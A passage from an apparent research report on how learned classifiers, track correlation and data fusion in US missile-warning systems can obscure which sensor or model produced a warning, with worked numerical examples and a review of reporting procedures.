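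That comparison measures calibration. *RadProPoser* (2025), which concerns radar estimates of human poses, uses the common method of averaging the gaps between stated confidence and observed frequency at several confidence levels. If a typing program were right in 75% of the cases it rated at 90%, the gap at that level would be 15 percentage points. Engineers could then fit a correction curve that turns 90% into 75%, but they would need many past cases with known answers.

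Published accuracy figures for classifiers usually do not reflect these percentages. The aircraft classifier in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) divides its belief among several types, and the test counts a prediction as correct if the class, or group of classes, with the most belief contains the true one. Accuracy measured this way does not show whether the leading type was ahead by one percentage point or 60. The classifier's accuracy was low for bombers and civilian airliners because they move alike and reflect radar about equally well.

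### Missiles missing from the training data

A classifier's calibration is reliable only for cases like those its developers checked. Softmax percentages always add up to 100% across the known types, so the classifier has to give a missile of a new type one of the old labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Radar HRRP Open Set Recognition Using Hierarchical Prototype Learning*, criticise the assumption behind traditional radar classifiers that training covers every category that will appear in use.

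A classifier's confidence can even rise as a missile becomes less like those in its training data. For example, a classifier might tell two types apart by burn time alone, after training on missiles that burned for about 90 seconds and others that burned for about 150. It might learn that the odds are even at 120 seconds and that each further second adds 0.05 to the log odds of the longer-burning type. It would then give a 180-second burn a 95% score for that type and a 300-second burn 99.99%, although no missile in its training data burned for nearly 300 seconds and one that did would probably be neither type.

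Learned radar detectors also tend to become overconfident when radar echoes differ from those in training, and may give high confidence to the wrong class, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Engineers generally cannot work out a detector's true performance in new conditions from its outputs and unlabelled data alone. They also need correct labels, which nobody will have in time if a country first fires a new missile in an attack.

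Engineers can design models that estimate their own uncertainty, and this sometimes works. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) describes a model whose estimated standard deviation was about 4 to 10 degrees on familiar data and reached 80 degrees on unfamiliar data. But the increase came mainly in the less certain half of the unfamiliar samples, so a low standard deviation did not guarantee that a target was familiar. The researchers also created the unfamiliar data by changing known conditions, whereas a foreign missile may differ in a way that nobody thought to simulate.

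Another remedy is to stop requiring the classifier to pick a known type. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a method that sorts targets in a hierarchy and can recognise unknown ones. In missile warning, a similar scheme might return "long-range ballistic missile, type unknown". That would help only if the message format and the crew's procedures allowed such an answer.

### How software matches tracks

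Track correlation also requires one choice among several that may fit. As when it links one satellite's detections over time, conventional software first predicts where each existing track should be. It then compares every prediction with every measurement from the other sensor. Kilometres alone would mislead here, because 10 km is a large error for a fresh track and a small one for a track that has gone five minutes without an update. Engineers therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the gap by its expected uncertainty:

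*d*² = *v*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *v*

Here *v* is the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and *S* is a matrix that combines the uncertainty of both. In one dimension, *d* is that difference divided by its standard deviation.

The software then discards implausible pairs, a step called gating. If errors in two dimensions follow a normal distribution, 99% of correct pairs will have a *d*² below 9.21, so an engineer might reject pairs with a higher value. A track that has gone without updates gets a wider gate in kilometres. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes this effect in a system that follows rival racing cars.

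The software then scores each remaining pair and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total. Usually no track or measurement may appear in more than one pair. The score can be *d*² itself, but *ModTrack* (2026) adds a term that grows with the size of *S*. Without this term, a track with a very vague prediction could score low with almost any measurement. Twenty tracks and twenty measurements allow about 2.4 billion billion complete pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all.

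Work connected to the Space Force still uses methods of this kind. Harris, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), who include a researcher at Space Systems Command, use the uncertainty in satellite orbits to match telescope observations to known satellites.

### Two assignments that fit almost equally well

Suppose two missiles launch from neighbouring sites and two satellites track both from different angles. The software easily matches the satellites' tracks and combines them into one track per missile. A few minutes after the engines stop, a radar detects three objects, A, B and C. On a flat grid in kilometres, the software predicts track 1 at (0, 0) and track 2 at (12, 0), with a combined standard deviation of 10 km in each direction. The radar places A at (5, 8), B at (6, −7) and C at (45, 10). The table gives *d*² for each pair of track and object.

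| | Object A | Object B | Object C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 21.25 |
| Track 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 11.89 |

C is above the limit of 9.21 for both tracks, so the software rules it out and may start a new track for it. Both existing tracks are closest to B, but only one can be matched with it. Matching track 1 with A and track 2 with B gives a total of 0.89 + 0.85 = 1.74. Swapping them gives a higher total, 1.13 + 0.85 = 1.98, so the software rejects the swap.

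If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen assignment is exp(0.24/2), or 1.13, times as likely as the swap. Assuming one of the two is right and neither was more likely beforehand, the chosen one has only a 53% chance of being correct. Moving B by 2 km in one direction would reverse the decision. Real systems also compare velocities, which would settle many such cases, but this helps less when missiles of similar range are heading the same way, because their velocities are similar.

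A wrong match can put a correct classification on the wrong missile. Suppose a classifier has correctly identified track 1 as a missile with a single warhead and track 2 as one that can carry several. The labels pass to the radar objects along with the track numbers. If the software has swapped the missiles, each carries the other's label, and an engineer who checked the classifier would find no error.

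Engineers have long had ways to preserve uncertainty about an assignment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes probabilistic data association, which updates a track with a weighted mixture of the candidates. Here it would put track 1 near (5.5, 1), roughly midway between A and B, where the radar detected nothing, and enlarge the track's stated uncertainty to compensate. Multiple-hypothesis tracking would carry both assignments forward as separate histories and drop the less likely one later, but it needs more computing. Conventional software can therefore lose the second-best assignment as easily as learned software can. Whether either kind keeps it depends on the algorithm and on what its designers chose to output.

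The rule of one measurement per track also fails when a missile separates, because one satellite track should then match several radar objects. A program has to identify which of them is the warhead. But a program like Resch's cannot run first, because it is designed for pieces that other software has already tracked from one measurement to the next. Classification and correlation each depend on the other's results, so an error in either can affect both.

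### What a learned model replaces

In the conventional method, people write the motion model and set the error sizes, the gate and the cost. A learned model can replace any of these without changing the others. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) describes a tracker that still computes a physical distance for each pair. A neural network sets the weight given to that distance, adds its own evidence, and estimates the measurement error used in the calculation. Another step converts the scores into shares, so a track's shares might be 53% for A and 47% for B. The software then averages the alternatives into one position with one uncertainty.

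Liu and Dai tested their learned tracker on 150 simulated sequences with up to 16 targets, using an error measure that combines inaccurate positions with missed and false targets. Its average error was 0.88, against 1.07 for the best conventional tracker and 1.59 for a multiple-hypothesis tracker, and it needed less than half the computing time of either. The conventional trackers had the advantage of using the simulator's true settings, but Liu and Dai limited how many hypotheses those trackers could keep. The learned tracker had trained on sequences from the same simulator, so the test does not show how it would handle unfamiliar motion.

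Much of the tracker's success depended on a hand-written rule that tracks must compete for measurements. When Liu and Dai removed the rule, the average error rose from 0.88 to 1.52, which is worse than the best conventional tracker. Like the ALCNet detector, the tracker is part learned and part engineered. Liu and Dai say its main limitation is that it compresses prolonged ambiguity into a single state. In a warning system, the tracker would lose information about that ambiguity before anyone composed a message.

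Because missile data are secret, much of the public research on learned association concerns satellites and debris. In *Deep Learning Enabled Uncorrelated Space Observation Association*, Decoto and Dayton (2020) trained a model with no built-in physics or orbital mechanics to find telescope observations that probably come from the same object. An engineer who later reviews the output of a model like this has no distance calculation to check.

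A narrower method shows how learned associations can become less accurate over time. In *Toward using Machine Learning (ML) models for data association and maneuver classification* (2021), Tran and Dills trained a network to compress and reconstruct simulated observations of one communications satellite from one ground telescope. If the network can reconstruct a new observation accurately, the software attributes it to that satellite. Tran and Dills set the error limit so that the software accepted 98% of the training data, from 2016. It accepted 90.6% of the same satellite's observations for 2017 and 91.6% for 2018. The method relies on a satellite's repeated behaviour. A missile flies only once, so it has no past behaviour on which to train a model.

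Language models have also been applied to track correlation. In *A Semantic Agent Architecture for Sensor Fusion in Multi-Sensor Space Debris Tracking*, Ramírez-Gallego (2026) gave GPT-5.4 agents written descriptions of observations from two kinds of camera and had them set the gates and costs for matching debris to tracks. The Hungarian algorithm then made the assignment. In a deliberately misleading scene with three crossing objects, a baseline that relied on distance and detector confidence matched one object correctly. The language-model version matched two and made no wrong matches, so it apparently left one track unmatched. Both methods got everything right in the other scene.

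Two synthetic scenes are far too few to establish accuracy, and Ramírez-Gallego calls the work a proof of concept. But the design matters for source attribution, because a log that listed only the Hungarian algorithm as the source of a match would omit the language model that supplied the costs.

### One type and one track number

By this point, software may have computed a score for every missile type, a distance for every pair and a total for every assignment it considered. The published reporting procedures require much less detail. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a predecessor of SI 534-16, sets out the voice report for theater warning. The operator gives the number of launches as "single" or "multiple", the nearest country, the direction of flight, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. The format has no line for a confidence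 score or a second-choice type. The other stations then concur or report only the lines on which they differ. Data messages carry more detail, including the track number, and may contain scores, but no released document shows that they do.

A correlation error can change "single" to "multiple". When a measurement falls outside a track's gate, the tracker may treat it as a new object and give the same missile a second number. If the crew sends a message for each number, SI 534-16 calls the mistake a "double release". According to the text Hayes quotes, the station must cancel one of the messages, as it would a false report, and report the valid missile by voice. The category covers only duplicates from the same station. When two stations report one missile under different numbers, the Missile Warning Center has to reconcile the reports in its summary.

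The opposite error, in which software merges two missiles into one track, is more dangerous. The crew will probably report only one missile, and nothing prompts them to check, just as when the false-track filter removes a missile. SI 534-16 classes failure to report a missile that meets the reporting criteria as a "mission failure".

"Event mistyping" includes confusing a theater missile with what the instruction calls a CEW event, which Hayes expands as combined early warning. For strategic missiles, the 2004 directive required operators to report "none" under areas at risk and did not require an impact time. If a classifier had labelled a theater missile as strategic and the crew had accepted the label, troops in its path could have heard a launch report without a place or a time, although the data message might still have warned them.

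A type label may also reflect caution instead of the most likely answer. SI 534-16 instructs the Missile Warning Center to give theater users a "worst case" scenario. If a classifier gave 53% to a less dangerous type and 47% to a more dangerous one, the center could reasonably report the more dangerous type. A recipient who saw only the label could not tell whether it was the classifier's best estimate or a precaution.

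Crews can correct a type later. Under the 2004 directive, the new type goes out as an update with the same track number, so recipients learn that the label has changed but not necessarily why. SI 534-16 counts an event as mistyped only if the error remains in the final report. A classifier that was often wrong at first but right by the final report would therefore have few recorded errors, even if its early labels had already prompted action. A station must explain the cause of a mistyping, if known, in its daily situation report. That explanation might reveal a faulty classifier, but only after commanders had received the warning.

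## How fusion combines evidence and drops its sources

Once software decides that two tracks belong to the same missile, it can merge them into one. Software or a crew may also combine several pieces of evidence into a single level of confidence that the missile is real. Engineers have standard formulas for both, most of them decades old. No public document shows which of these formulas ITW/AA uses, so the worked examples below use invented numbers and illustrate the methods rather than the American system.

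### Merging two positions

A tracker attaches a covariance to each position it estimates. This is a matrix that describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction and how errors in different directions go together. Along a single line it is just the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. If estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ have covariances *P*₁ and *P*₂ and their errors are independent, the inverse-covariance formula merges them with the smallest average squared error:

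*P*⁻¹ = *P*₁⁻¹ + *P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P*(*P*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + *P*₂⁻¹*x*₂)

*On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014), a US Navy paper on missile defence, uses this formula to merge a ship's own track of a missile with one from a remote source.

Suppose one satellite's track puts a missile 100 km along a line, with a standard deviation of 10 km, and another's puts it at 130 km, with a standard deviation of 20 km. The inverse variances are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the first estimate gets four times the weight. The merged position is 106 km, with a standard deviation of 8.9 km. Now suppose both satellites put the missile at 106 km, each with a standard deviation of 12.6 km. The formula again gives 106 km and 8.9 km. The satellites disagreed by 30 km in the first case and agreed in the second, but the merged tracks are identical because the formula calculates the new uncertainty from the stated errors alone, without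 using the distance between the estimates.

A tracker that follows position and velocity in three dimensions needs six numbers for the estimate and 21 for its covariance. Two such tracks contain 54 numbers, and the merged track contains 27. Many different pairs of tracks would produce the same 27 numbers, so nobody can recover the original pair from them, let alone identify the software that produced it.

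### Merging evidence that a launch is real

For a yes-or-no question, the usual method starts with prior odds, the odds of a real launch before anyone considers the new evidence. It multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the launch is real than if it is not:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

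Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds gives a probability. The table uses prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and three invented sets of evidence. The infrared rule is conventional software.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio from infrared rule | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio from learned classifier | 20 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio from radar | 30 | 30 | 30 |
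| Product of the ratios | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Probability that the launch is real | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Probability without the learned classifier | 1.5% | 0.03% | 23% |

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither answer. In case B, the infrared rule therefore contributes nothing and the classifier provides most of the evidence, while in case C the classifier makes no difference. A commander who received only the 23% figure could not tell these cases apart, even though a fault in the classifier would invalidate the warning in case B and have no effect on it in case C.

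The result also depends on the prior odds, which someone has to choose and might reasonably set higher in a crisis. If they were 1 to 10,000, the evidence in the table would give 75% instead of 23%. With those odds and a radar ratio of only 3, case A would again give 23%. The same output could therefore reflect strong radar evidence or a more pessimistic view of world events.

Attribution is not difficult in principle, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each source a definite share of the total. The classifier's share is 29% in case A, 67% in case B and zero in case C. If the software stored the prior odds and the three ratios beside the result, an engineer could work out these shares at any time. This information is lost only if a designer has the software discard those inputs after computing the result.

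Getting a likelihood ratio from a learned classifier also requires knowing how common real missiles were in its training data. Classifiers usually output probabilities, and even a well-calibrated probability reflects that frequency, so an engineer has to divide the classifier's odds by the odds in the training data. An output of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If half the training tracks were real missiles, the likelihood ratio is 19. If one in a thousand was real, it is about 19,000. If fusion software used the wrong training odds after somebody retrained the classifier, the ratio could be off by a factor of a thousand even though the classifier's output looked the same.

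### Two processors reading the same satellite data

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the launch is real, learning one result does not change the probability of another. Two programs that process the same satellite frames usually violate this condition. A sunlit cloud that looks enough like a missile to trigger the infrared rule is also more likely than an ordinary cloud to trigger the classifier.

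In case A, suppose the classifier labels 80% of real launches and 4% of false events as missiles, a ratio of 20. But among false events that have already satisfied the infrared rule, it labels 40% as missiles, because these look most like launches. If it still labels 80% of real launches as missiles, the correct ratio is 2, and the probability of a real launch falls from 23% to 2.9%. If the classifier's output always matched the rule's, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would be 1.5%, the same as without the classifier.

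The correct ratio for a classifier thus depends on what other evidence the software has already counted. Engineers need to know that the rule and the classifier use the same satellite to choose the right ratio, so source attribution affects both the accuracy of the warning and a commander's ability to question it.

### Counting one estimate twice

The extreme case is a tracker that merges a position estimate with a copy of itself. If the estimate has a 10 km error, the inverse-covariance formula halves the variance and the stated error falls to 7.1 km, but the position doesn't change and the copy adds no information about the missile. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) and *State Estimation* (2026) both use a duplicated estimate to explain why software must not treat related data as independent.

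This false accuracy can also make the software reject correct pairs. The matching limit described earlier, a *d*² of 9.21, normally rejects 1% of them. If double counting has halved the stated variance and the radar's own error is negligible, *d*² doubles for every pair and the software will reject 10% of the correct ones. Each rejection could make one missile look like two.

Repeated exchanges make the problem worse. *State Estimation* calls this circular reasoning. Suppose two stations each begin with an error of 10 km and take turns sending each other their latest estimate. If each station merges what it receives as if it were new information, the stated error falls to 7.1 km after the first message, 5.8 km after the second and 2.2 km after the sixth. Even if the original estimates were independent, combining them could not reduce the true error below 7.1 km.

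A warning network could create such a loop without anyone sending an obvious duplicate. For example, a control station might send a satellite track to a radar site to show it where to look, and the site might blend that track into its own before reporting. A correlation centre that merged the radar report with the original satellite track would count the satellite's data twice. The 2011 architecture's check for duplicate messages would not catch a satellite estimate inside a radar report.

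Engineers can prevent double counting exactly if they control how data move. Julier's lecture slides, *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, compare several ways to do this. Every station can broadcast its raw observations, as some networks do, but this needs a lot of bandwidth. A central station can subtract whatever it previously sent out from what comes back. Or stations can connect in a tree, with only one path between any two, and record what each link has already carried. In a network with arbitrary loops, no method using only exchanges between neighbouring stations can both avoid false confidence and be as accurate as possible. Julier concludes that tracking these dependencies properly is "extremely challenging".

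ITW/AA is fairly orderly, with stations reporting to a few centres, so subtraction might well be feasible. But a network that must survive an attack needs more than one path for its messages, and a tree allows only one. Hundreds of new low-orbit relay satellites would also add routes by which the same observation could arrive twice.

### Merging tracks whose errors are related

Two different tracks can also share errors. Both trackers may use the same model of how missiles move, so an unexpected manoeuvre puts both wrong in the same direction. Statisticians call such errors correlated, which is a different matter from the track correlation that decides whether two tracks belong together, although each affects the other. Earlier methods for matching tracks assumed uncorrelated errors. Bar-Shalom (1981), in *On the track-to-track correlation problem*, introduced a test that allows for correlation.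 In the notation used above, the scaled distance becomes:

*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)ᵀ (*P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁₂ − *P*₁₂ᵀ)⁻¹ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The new term *P*₁₂, the cross-covariance, measures how much the two tracks' errors vary together. Suppose two tracks lie 30 km apart along a line, and each position error has a standard deviation of 10 km. If the errors are independent, *d*² is 4.5, which is below the 99% limit of 6.63 for one dimension, so the software may treat the tracks as one missile. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, *d*² is 9 and the software should keep the tracks apart. Shared errors cancel when one position is subtracted from the other, so a remaining gap of 30 km is stronger evidence of two missiles. A program that wrongly treated the errors as independent could merge the tracks.

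Bar-Shalom and Leon Campo published a related formula in 1986 for merging tracks that software has already matched. For two tracks with 10 km errors, it gives a merged error of 7.1 km if the errors are independent, 8.7 km if their correlation is 0.5 and 10 km if they are identical. But the formula requires the cross-covariance of the errors. Serakos notes that the part of it that comes from a shared motion model is negligible for a missile coasting under gravity, because its path is predictable. That helps after burnout but not while the engines are running, when the satellites do most of their tracking.

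Learned software makes the cross-covariance harder to calculate. If two trackers receive positions from the same neural detector, their errors may be related in ways that no motion model describes. Graf shows that engineers cannot find this relationship by studying each source's errors separately, because the errors can be independent or strongly related whether or not their patterns are similar. Engineers need errors from both sources at the same moments, which they can calculate only for past launches whose true trajectory they know.

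### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious alternative in 1997 for cases in which nobody knows the cross-covariance. Covariance intersection looks like the inverse-covariance formula but splits a fixed amount of weight between the estimates:

*P*⁻¹ = *ωP*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P*[*ωP*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹*x*₂]

The software chooses the weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the merged uncertainty by some measure, such as the sum of the variances. If the two estimates are copies of one estimate with a 10 km error, the merged estimate also has a 10 km error, whatever the weight.

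The drawback is that the method also ignores some real information. If one track has an error of 10 km along a line and another has 20 km, covariance intersection returns the first unchanged and ignores the second. It does better when two sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose satellite A's error is 5 km from north to south and 20 km from east to west, while satellite B's is the reverse. The method gives an error of 6.9 km in both directions, much smaller than either satellite's 20 km error. If engineers knew the errors were independent, they could use the ordinary formula and get 4.9 km.

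*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) states that, for any unknown correlation between the inputs, the covariance reported by covariance intersection will not be smaller than the actual one, provided that neither input understates its own error. If a neural network that estimates a missile's position within a pixel has an error of 10 km but reports 5 km, it violates this condition, and covariance intersection can pass on the understated figure.

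The method also keeps no record of its sources. Fusing two copies of an estimate with a 10 km error produces a position with a 10 km error. Fusing two independent estimates that agree and have 10 km errors produces the same result, so the output cannot show whether there was one source or two. Engineers value the method partly because they can use it without knowing this. Forsling and colleagues give the example of a network of connected cars, where it soon becomes "impossible to keep track of which sensor has actually extracted what information". A military warning network is smaller and more tightly controlled than road traffic, so its designers have less excuse for not keeping that record.

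Julier calls the version for other kinds of evidence the weighted geometric mean. Applied with equal weights to the infrared rule and the classifier in case A, it replaces the product of 50 and 20 with their geometric mean, about 32. This avoids counting the satellite data twice, but adding the radar evidence then gives a probability of about 0.9%, lower than the 1.5% that the rule and radar would give without the classifier. In missile warning, excessive caution can delay or suppress a real alarm, so designers have a reason to measure how sources are related instead of always assuming the worst-case correlation. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes methods for completely unknown correlation as mature and partial knowledge of correlation as an active research area.

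### Dividing the credit after an early filter

When a system keeps its inputs, engineers can sometimes calculate exactly how much each sensor contributed to a merged position. Graf describes a matrix method that finds the directions in which two sensors' contributions separate and gives each sensor a share in each direction. For satellites A and B above, the ordinary formula would attribute to A 94% of the information about north–south position and 6% of the information about east–west position. The shares have this meaning only if the measurement model is linear, the engineers know the covariances and the errors are independent. With three or more sensors, no single set of directions generally separates all the contributions.

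A learned filter early in the process creates a more basic problem. In its trial, the Space Force's false-track filter removed 80% of false tracks and no real ones. Taken at face value, those results give a likelihood ratio of 5 for passing the filter, because all real tracks pass and only a fifth of false ones do. Suppose a conventional rule later in the chain accepts every real track and 2% of all false tracks, for a ratio of 50. Multiplying the two ratios gives 250.

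But the false tracks that satisfy the rule may also pass the filter. Of 1,000 false tracks, 200 would pass the filter, and all 20 that satisfy the rule might be among them. The combined ratio would then be 50, not 250. If an engineer counts the filter first, it contributes a factor of 5 and the rule contributes 10. If the engineer counts the rule first, it contributes the whole 50 and the filter contributes a factor of 1, which adds nothing. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the evidence came from the learned filter. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages the contributions over every possible order. Applied to the logarithms of these factors, it would give the filter a factor of about 2.2 and the rule about 22. This divides the credit fairly, but it does not predict what would happen if someone removed the filter.

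If the filter discards a real track, the fused assessment might describe one missile instead of two, or be based on radar alone. An engineer who added up the contributions in the surviving record would find none from the filter, even though this is the case where the filter does the most harm.

A learned detector can have a similar effect on a tracker that scores its tracks over time. In the design Serakos describes, a track's score rises when a new measurement matches the track and falls when none does, and the tracker deletes tracks whose scores fall too low. A track's total score is the sum of a radar score and an infrared score. If a learned detector missed a dim missile in several frames, the infrared score would fall and the tracker might delete the track. The tracker keeps the two scores separately and could report both, but a message with only the total would not show which sensor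 had lost the missile.

### Raw data, tracks or decisions

How much a fusion centre can reconstruct depends on what the stations send it. They can send raw data, such as pixels and radar echoes, or process the data and send only tracks. They can also process it further and send decisions, such as "missile, high confidence".

| What stations send | What the fusion centre can still examine | What it can no longer see |
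|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Faint signals, background and other explanations for a detection | Anything the sensor itself removed |
| Tracks | Position, motion, stated errors and the sending station | Rejected detections, alternative matches and errors the tracks share |
| Decisions | Each station's conclusion | How strong the evidence was and how close the alternatives came |

In principle, fusion is most accurate when it uses raw data. Roecker and McGillem (1988) compared merging two sensors' measurements with merging their finished tracks, and Sharma's doctoral thesis (2023) describes track-level fusion as suboptimal. Sharma adds that the fusion centre often cannot calculate how the tracks' errors are related. An engineer who has only the tracks may therefore have to use a cautious method such as covariance intersection.

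Bar-Shalom and Chen (2006) explain in *Multisensor Track-to-Track Association for Tracks with Dependent Errors* that bandwidth is the usual reason for sending tracks anyway. A track can be described by 27 numbers at eight bytes each, or 216 bytes. A frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at two bytes each takes up two million bytes, about 9,000 times as much.

Institutions can also prefer to share processed data. At a conference in March 2026, Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman said that some government agencies have sensors that could help missile defence but do not want to share raw data, partly because of classification. In SpaceNews' *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026), Elder says that some organisations would rather share "fully vetted" final products they can stand behind. Vetting probably removes many errors, but the agency that receives the product may not learn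 which software produced it and cannot check how far the product's errors overlap with those of other sources.

Combining decisions discards the most detail, but it can keep the sources easier to identify than combining raw data does. If two stations each report a missile and the centre requires both to agree, it is clear which stations contributed. A program that combines raw data from both stations has more evidence, but it may no longer be possible to separate each station's contribution to the output.

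The American chain appears to combine these approaches, because the Missile Warning Center compares reports from different stations after Buckley has done its own fusion. The center's record could therefore list every station correctly and still omit what happened during Buckley's fusion.

### One network from sensor to answer

Engineers could replace the separate stages with one neural network that takes in infrared frames and radar echoes and produces a probability of attack. They would train all its parts together to get the final answer right, an approach called end-to-end learning. The network would not need to compute a likelihood ratio for each sensor, and its internal values might not correspond to a detection, a track or a match.

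In such a network, the sensors may not have separate contributions. Suppose it gives a probability of 90% when an infrared pattern and a radar pattern appear together, and 5% when either is missing. Removing the infrared data lowers the probability by 85 percentage points, and so does removing the radar data. The two effects add up to 170 points, although the evidence raised the probability by only 85. An engineer could record that the result depended on both patterns appearing together, but any division of the 85 points between the sensors would be a convention.

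A log that named the network and its version would correctly identify the whole judgment as learned, which would make one part of source attribution easier. Connecting the judgment to a sensor would be harder. If a radar site later reported a fault, an officer would have no infrared-only result to use instead unless the designers had built the system to produce one.

No public evidence shows that any state uses end-to-end fusion for missile warning, and the shortage of training data is a good reason not to. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to simulate one for every sensor at once, including how the sensors' errors are related. Researchers faced a milder form of this problem in protecting sites from intruders, where attacks are also rare and damaging. In *Coordinated Machine Learning and Decision Support for Situation Awareness*, a Sandia National Laboratories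 report, Brannon, Conrad and colleagues (2007) designed a site-protection system that used neural networks to fuse ground-sensor and other data. They suggested that a lack of rich training data might explain why few people had used such networks for situation awareness.

Brannon and colleagues' design assessed the situation in a separate stage after fusion, which gave engineers a point at which to inspect the fused data. They also warned that filtering out too much during fusion would weaken a decision maker's understanding and could reduce the user's trust in the system. Simulation and neural networks have improved greatly since 2007, so a shortage of real examples is less of a barrier than it was. But better simulation does not give an end-to-end network intermediate results that a crew can check.

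### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The September 2026 request for fusion software from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) describes in unusual detail what the Pentagon wants next. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* must take in geospatial data as well as the radar, imagery, video and intelligence reports already mentioned. It must make results available within five seconds, though DIU would prefer two. Its "confidence-scored alerts" could also feed automated processes under human supervision.

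Peck's news report quotes the phrase about alerts but omits DIU's requirement that outputs feature "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Provenance normally means a record of where data came from and what happened to them on the way. DIU also requires documentation that lets the government evaluate the algorithms, the models, and the training and test data. So at least one Pentagon office has asked suppliers in writing for traceable results, not just a confidence score.

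A weak solution could still meet DIU's wording. DIU does not define provenance, and a list of the sensors behind an alert might satisfy the term without identifying the models that processed their data. The documentation would show the government which parts of the product are learned, but it need not link them to a particular alert. DIU also asks for better "attribution", but it uses the word to mean assigning events to threat actors and platforms. Peck describes the planned system as open-source, but DIU asks only for open standards, so outsiders may not be able to inspect the code.

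Changes to the software would complicate the record. DIU wants the product to update its models of weapons' performance continuously and in real time, and it will favour companies that can automate retraining. As with FORGE, a record would have to include software versions, but this product's models could change enough in a day to give identical sensor data different scores.

Storage should not be an obstacle. DIU expects a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes. The normal flow adds up to 10 to 16 terabytes a year, which a few ordinary hard drives could hold, and DIU already requires the product to store several years of data. The normal flow is also less than one high-definition video stream typically needs, which suggests that, outside the bursts, the product would mostly receive data that other systems had already processed. A record that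 began when the data arrived would not cover any learned components in those systems.

Intelligence reports could also cause double counting. If an analyst wrote a report about a launch from a missile-warning satellite's data, and the product received both the report and the satellite's own track, it might count them as two sources in agreement. To avoid this, the software would need a record of which satellite the analyst had relied on. That record might be missing if an agency shared only its finished conclusion, as Elder says some prefer to do.

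The DIU solicitation does not mention ITW/AA, and its references to space threats and intelligence analysis suggest a broader use than nuclear warning. DIU plans to begin with a prototype, which companies must first demonstrate in an unclassified test environment. If the prototype succeeds, the government may award a production contract without another competition, so the product could reach some users quickly. Using it for nuclear warning would require a separate decision, and nobody has publicly announced one.

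## Whether two sensors still confirm each other independently

Infrared satellites and ground radars tend to make different mistakes because they measure different things. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust in an infrared image, but it returns no radar echo. The aurora or an old satellite can produce a misleading echo, but neither gives off heat like a rocket engine. False alarms in both channels at once should therefore be very rare, unless something other than the sensors links the channels.

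The Pentagon relies on this difference. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) states that the radars "independently confirm" whether a launch detected by satellite is an inbound threat. The two sensors also measure slightly different things, since the satellite detects that something has launched and the radar measures where it is going after the engines have stopped.

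### What needs a second sensor

SI 534-16 does not require two sensors for every report. One sensor system or its operator can release a notification. According to Hayes, SI 534-16 mentions dual phenomenology when it defines "warning coverage", which describes how well the network could confirm a launch. Warning coverage depends on separate ratings for the infrared and radar systems: green for covering at least 75% of the threat area, yellow for 25% to 75%, and red for less.

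The second sensor matters more at the conferences that follow. In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) describe three levels of conference, which they assume have existed since about 1975. A possible launch leads to a missile display conference. If a different type of sensor confirms the launch, a threat assessment conference usually follows. A missile attack conference, at which the president decides whether to respond, normally requires NORAD to report high confidence.

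| Step | Does it require both infrared and radar? |
|---|---|
| First notification | No |
| Missile display conference | No |
| Notifying the president | Not in Blair's 2019 timeline |
| Threat assessment conference | Usually |
| Missile attack conference | Normally, but not in a crisis |
| The president's order | No requirement in these accounts |

From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, but never more than two threat assessment conferences. At least 95% of the alarms therefore ended at the first level, the display conference. Crews could dismiss an alarm for reasons unrelated to a second sensor, so not all of these dismissals can be attributed to one. No missile attack conference had taken place when Barrett and colleagues wrote.

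The accounts differ on what counts as high confidence. Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD normally needs confirmation from more than one radar system. They also quote an older book by Blair, which says that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough. Under this rule, political tension could take the place of radar. In a crisis, one type of sensor could be enough, and NORAD might even treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. If these rules still apply, a learned infrared detector could contribute to a high-confidence warning that no radar had confirmed during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

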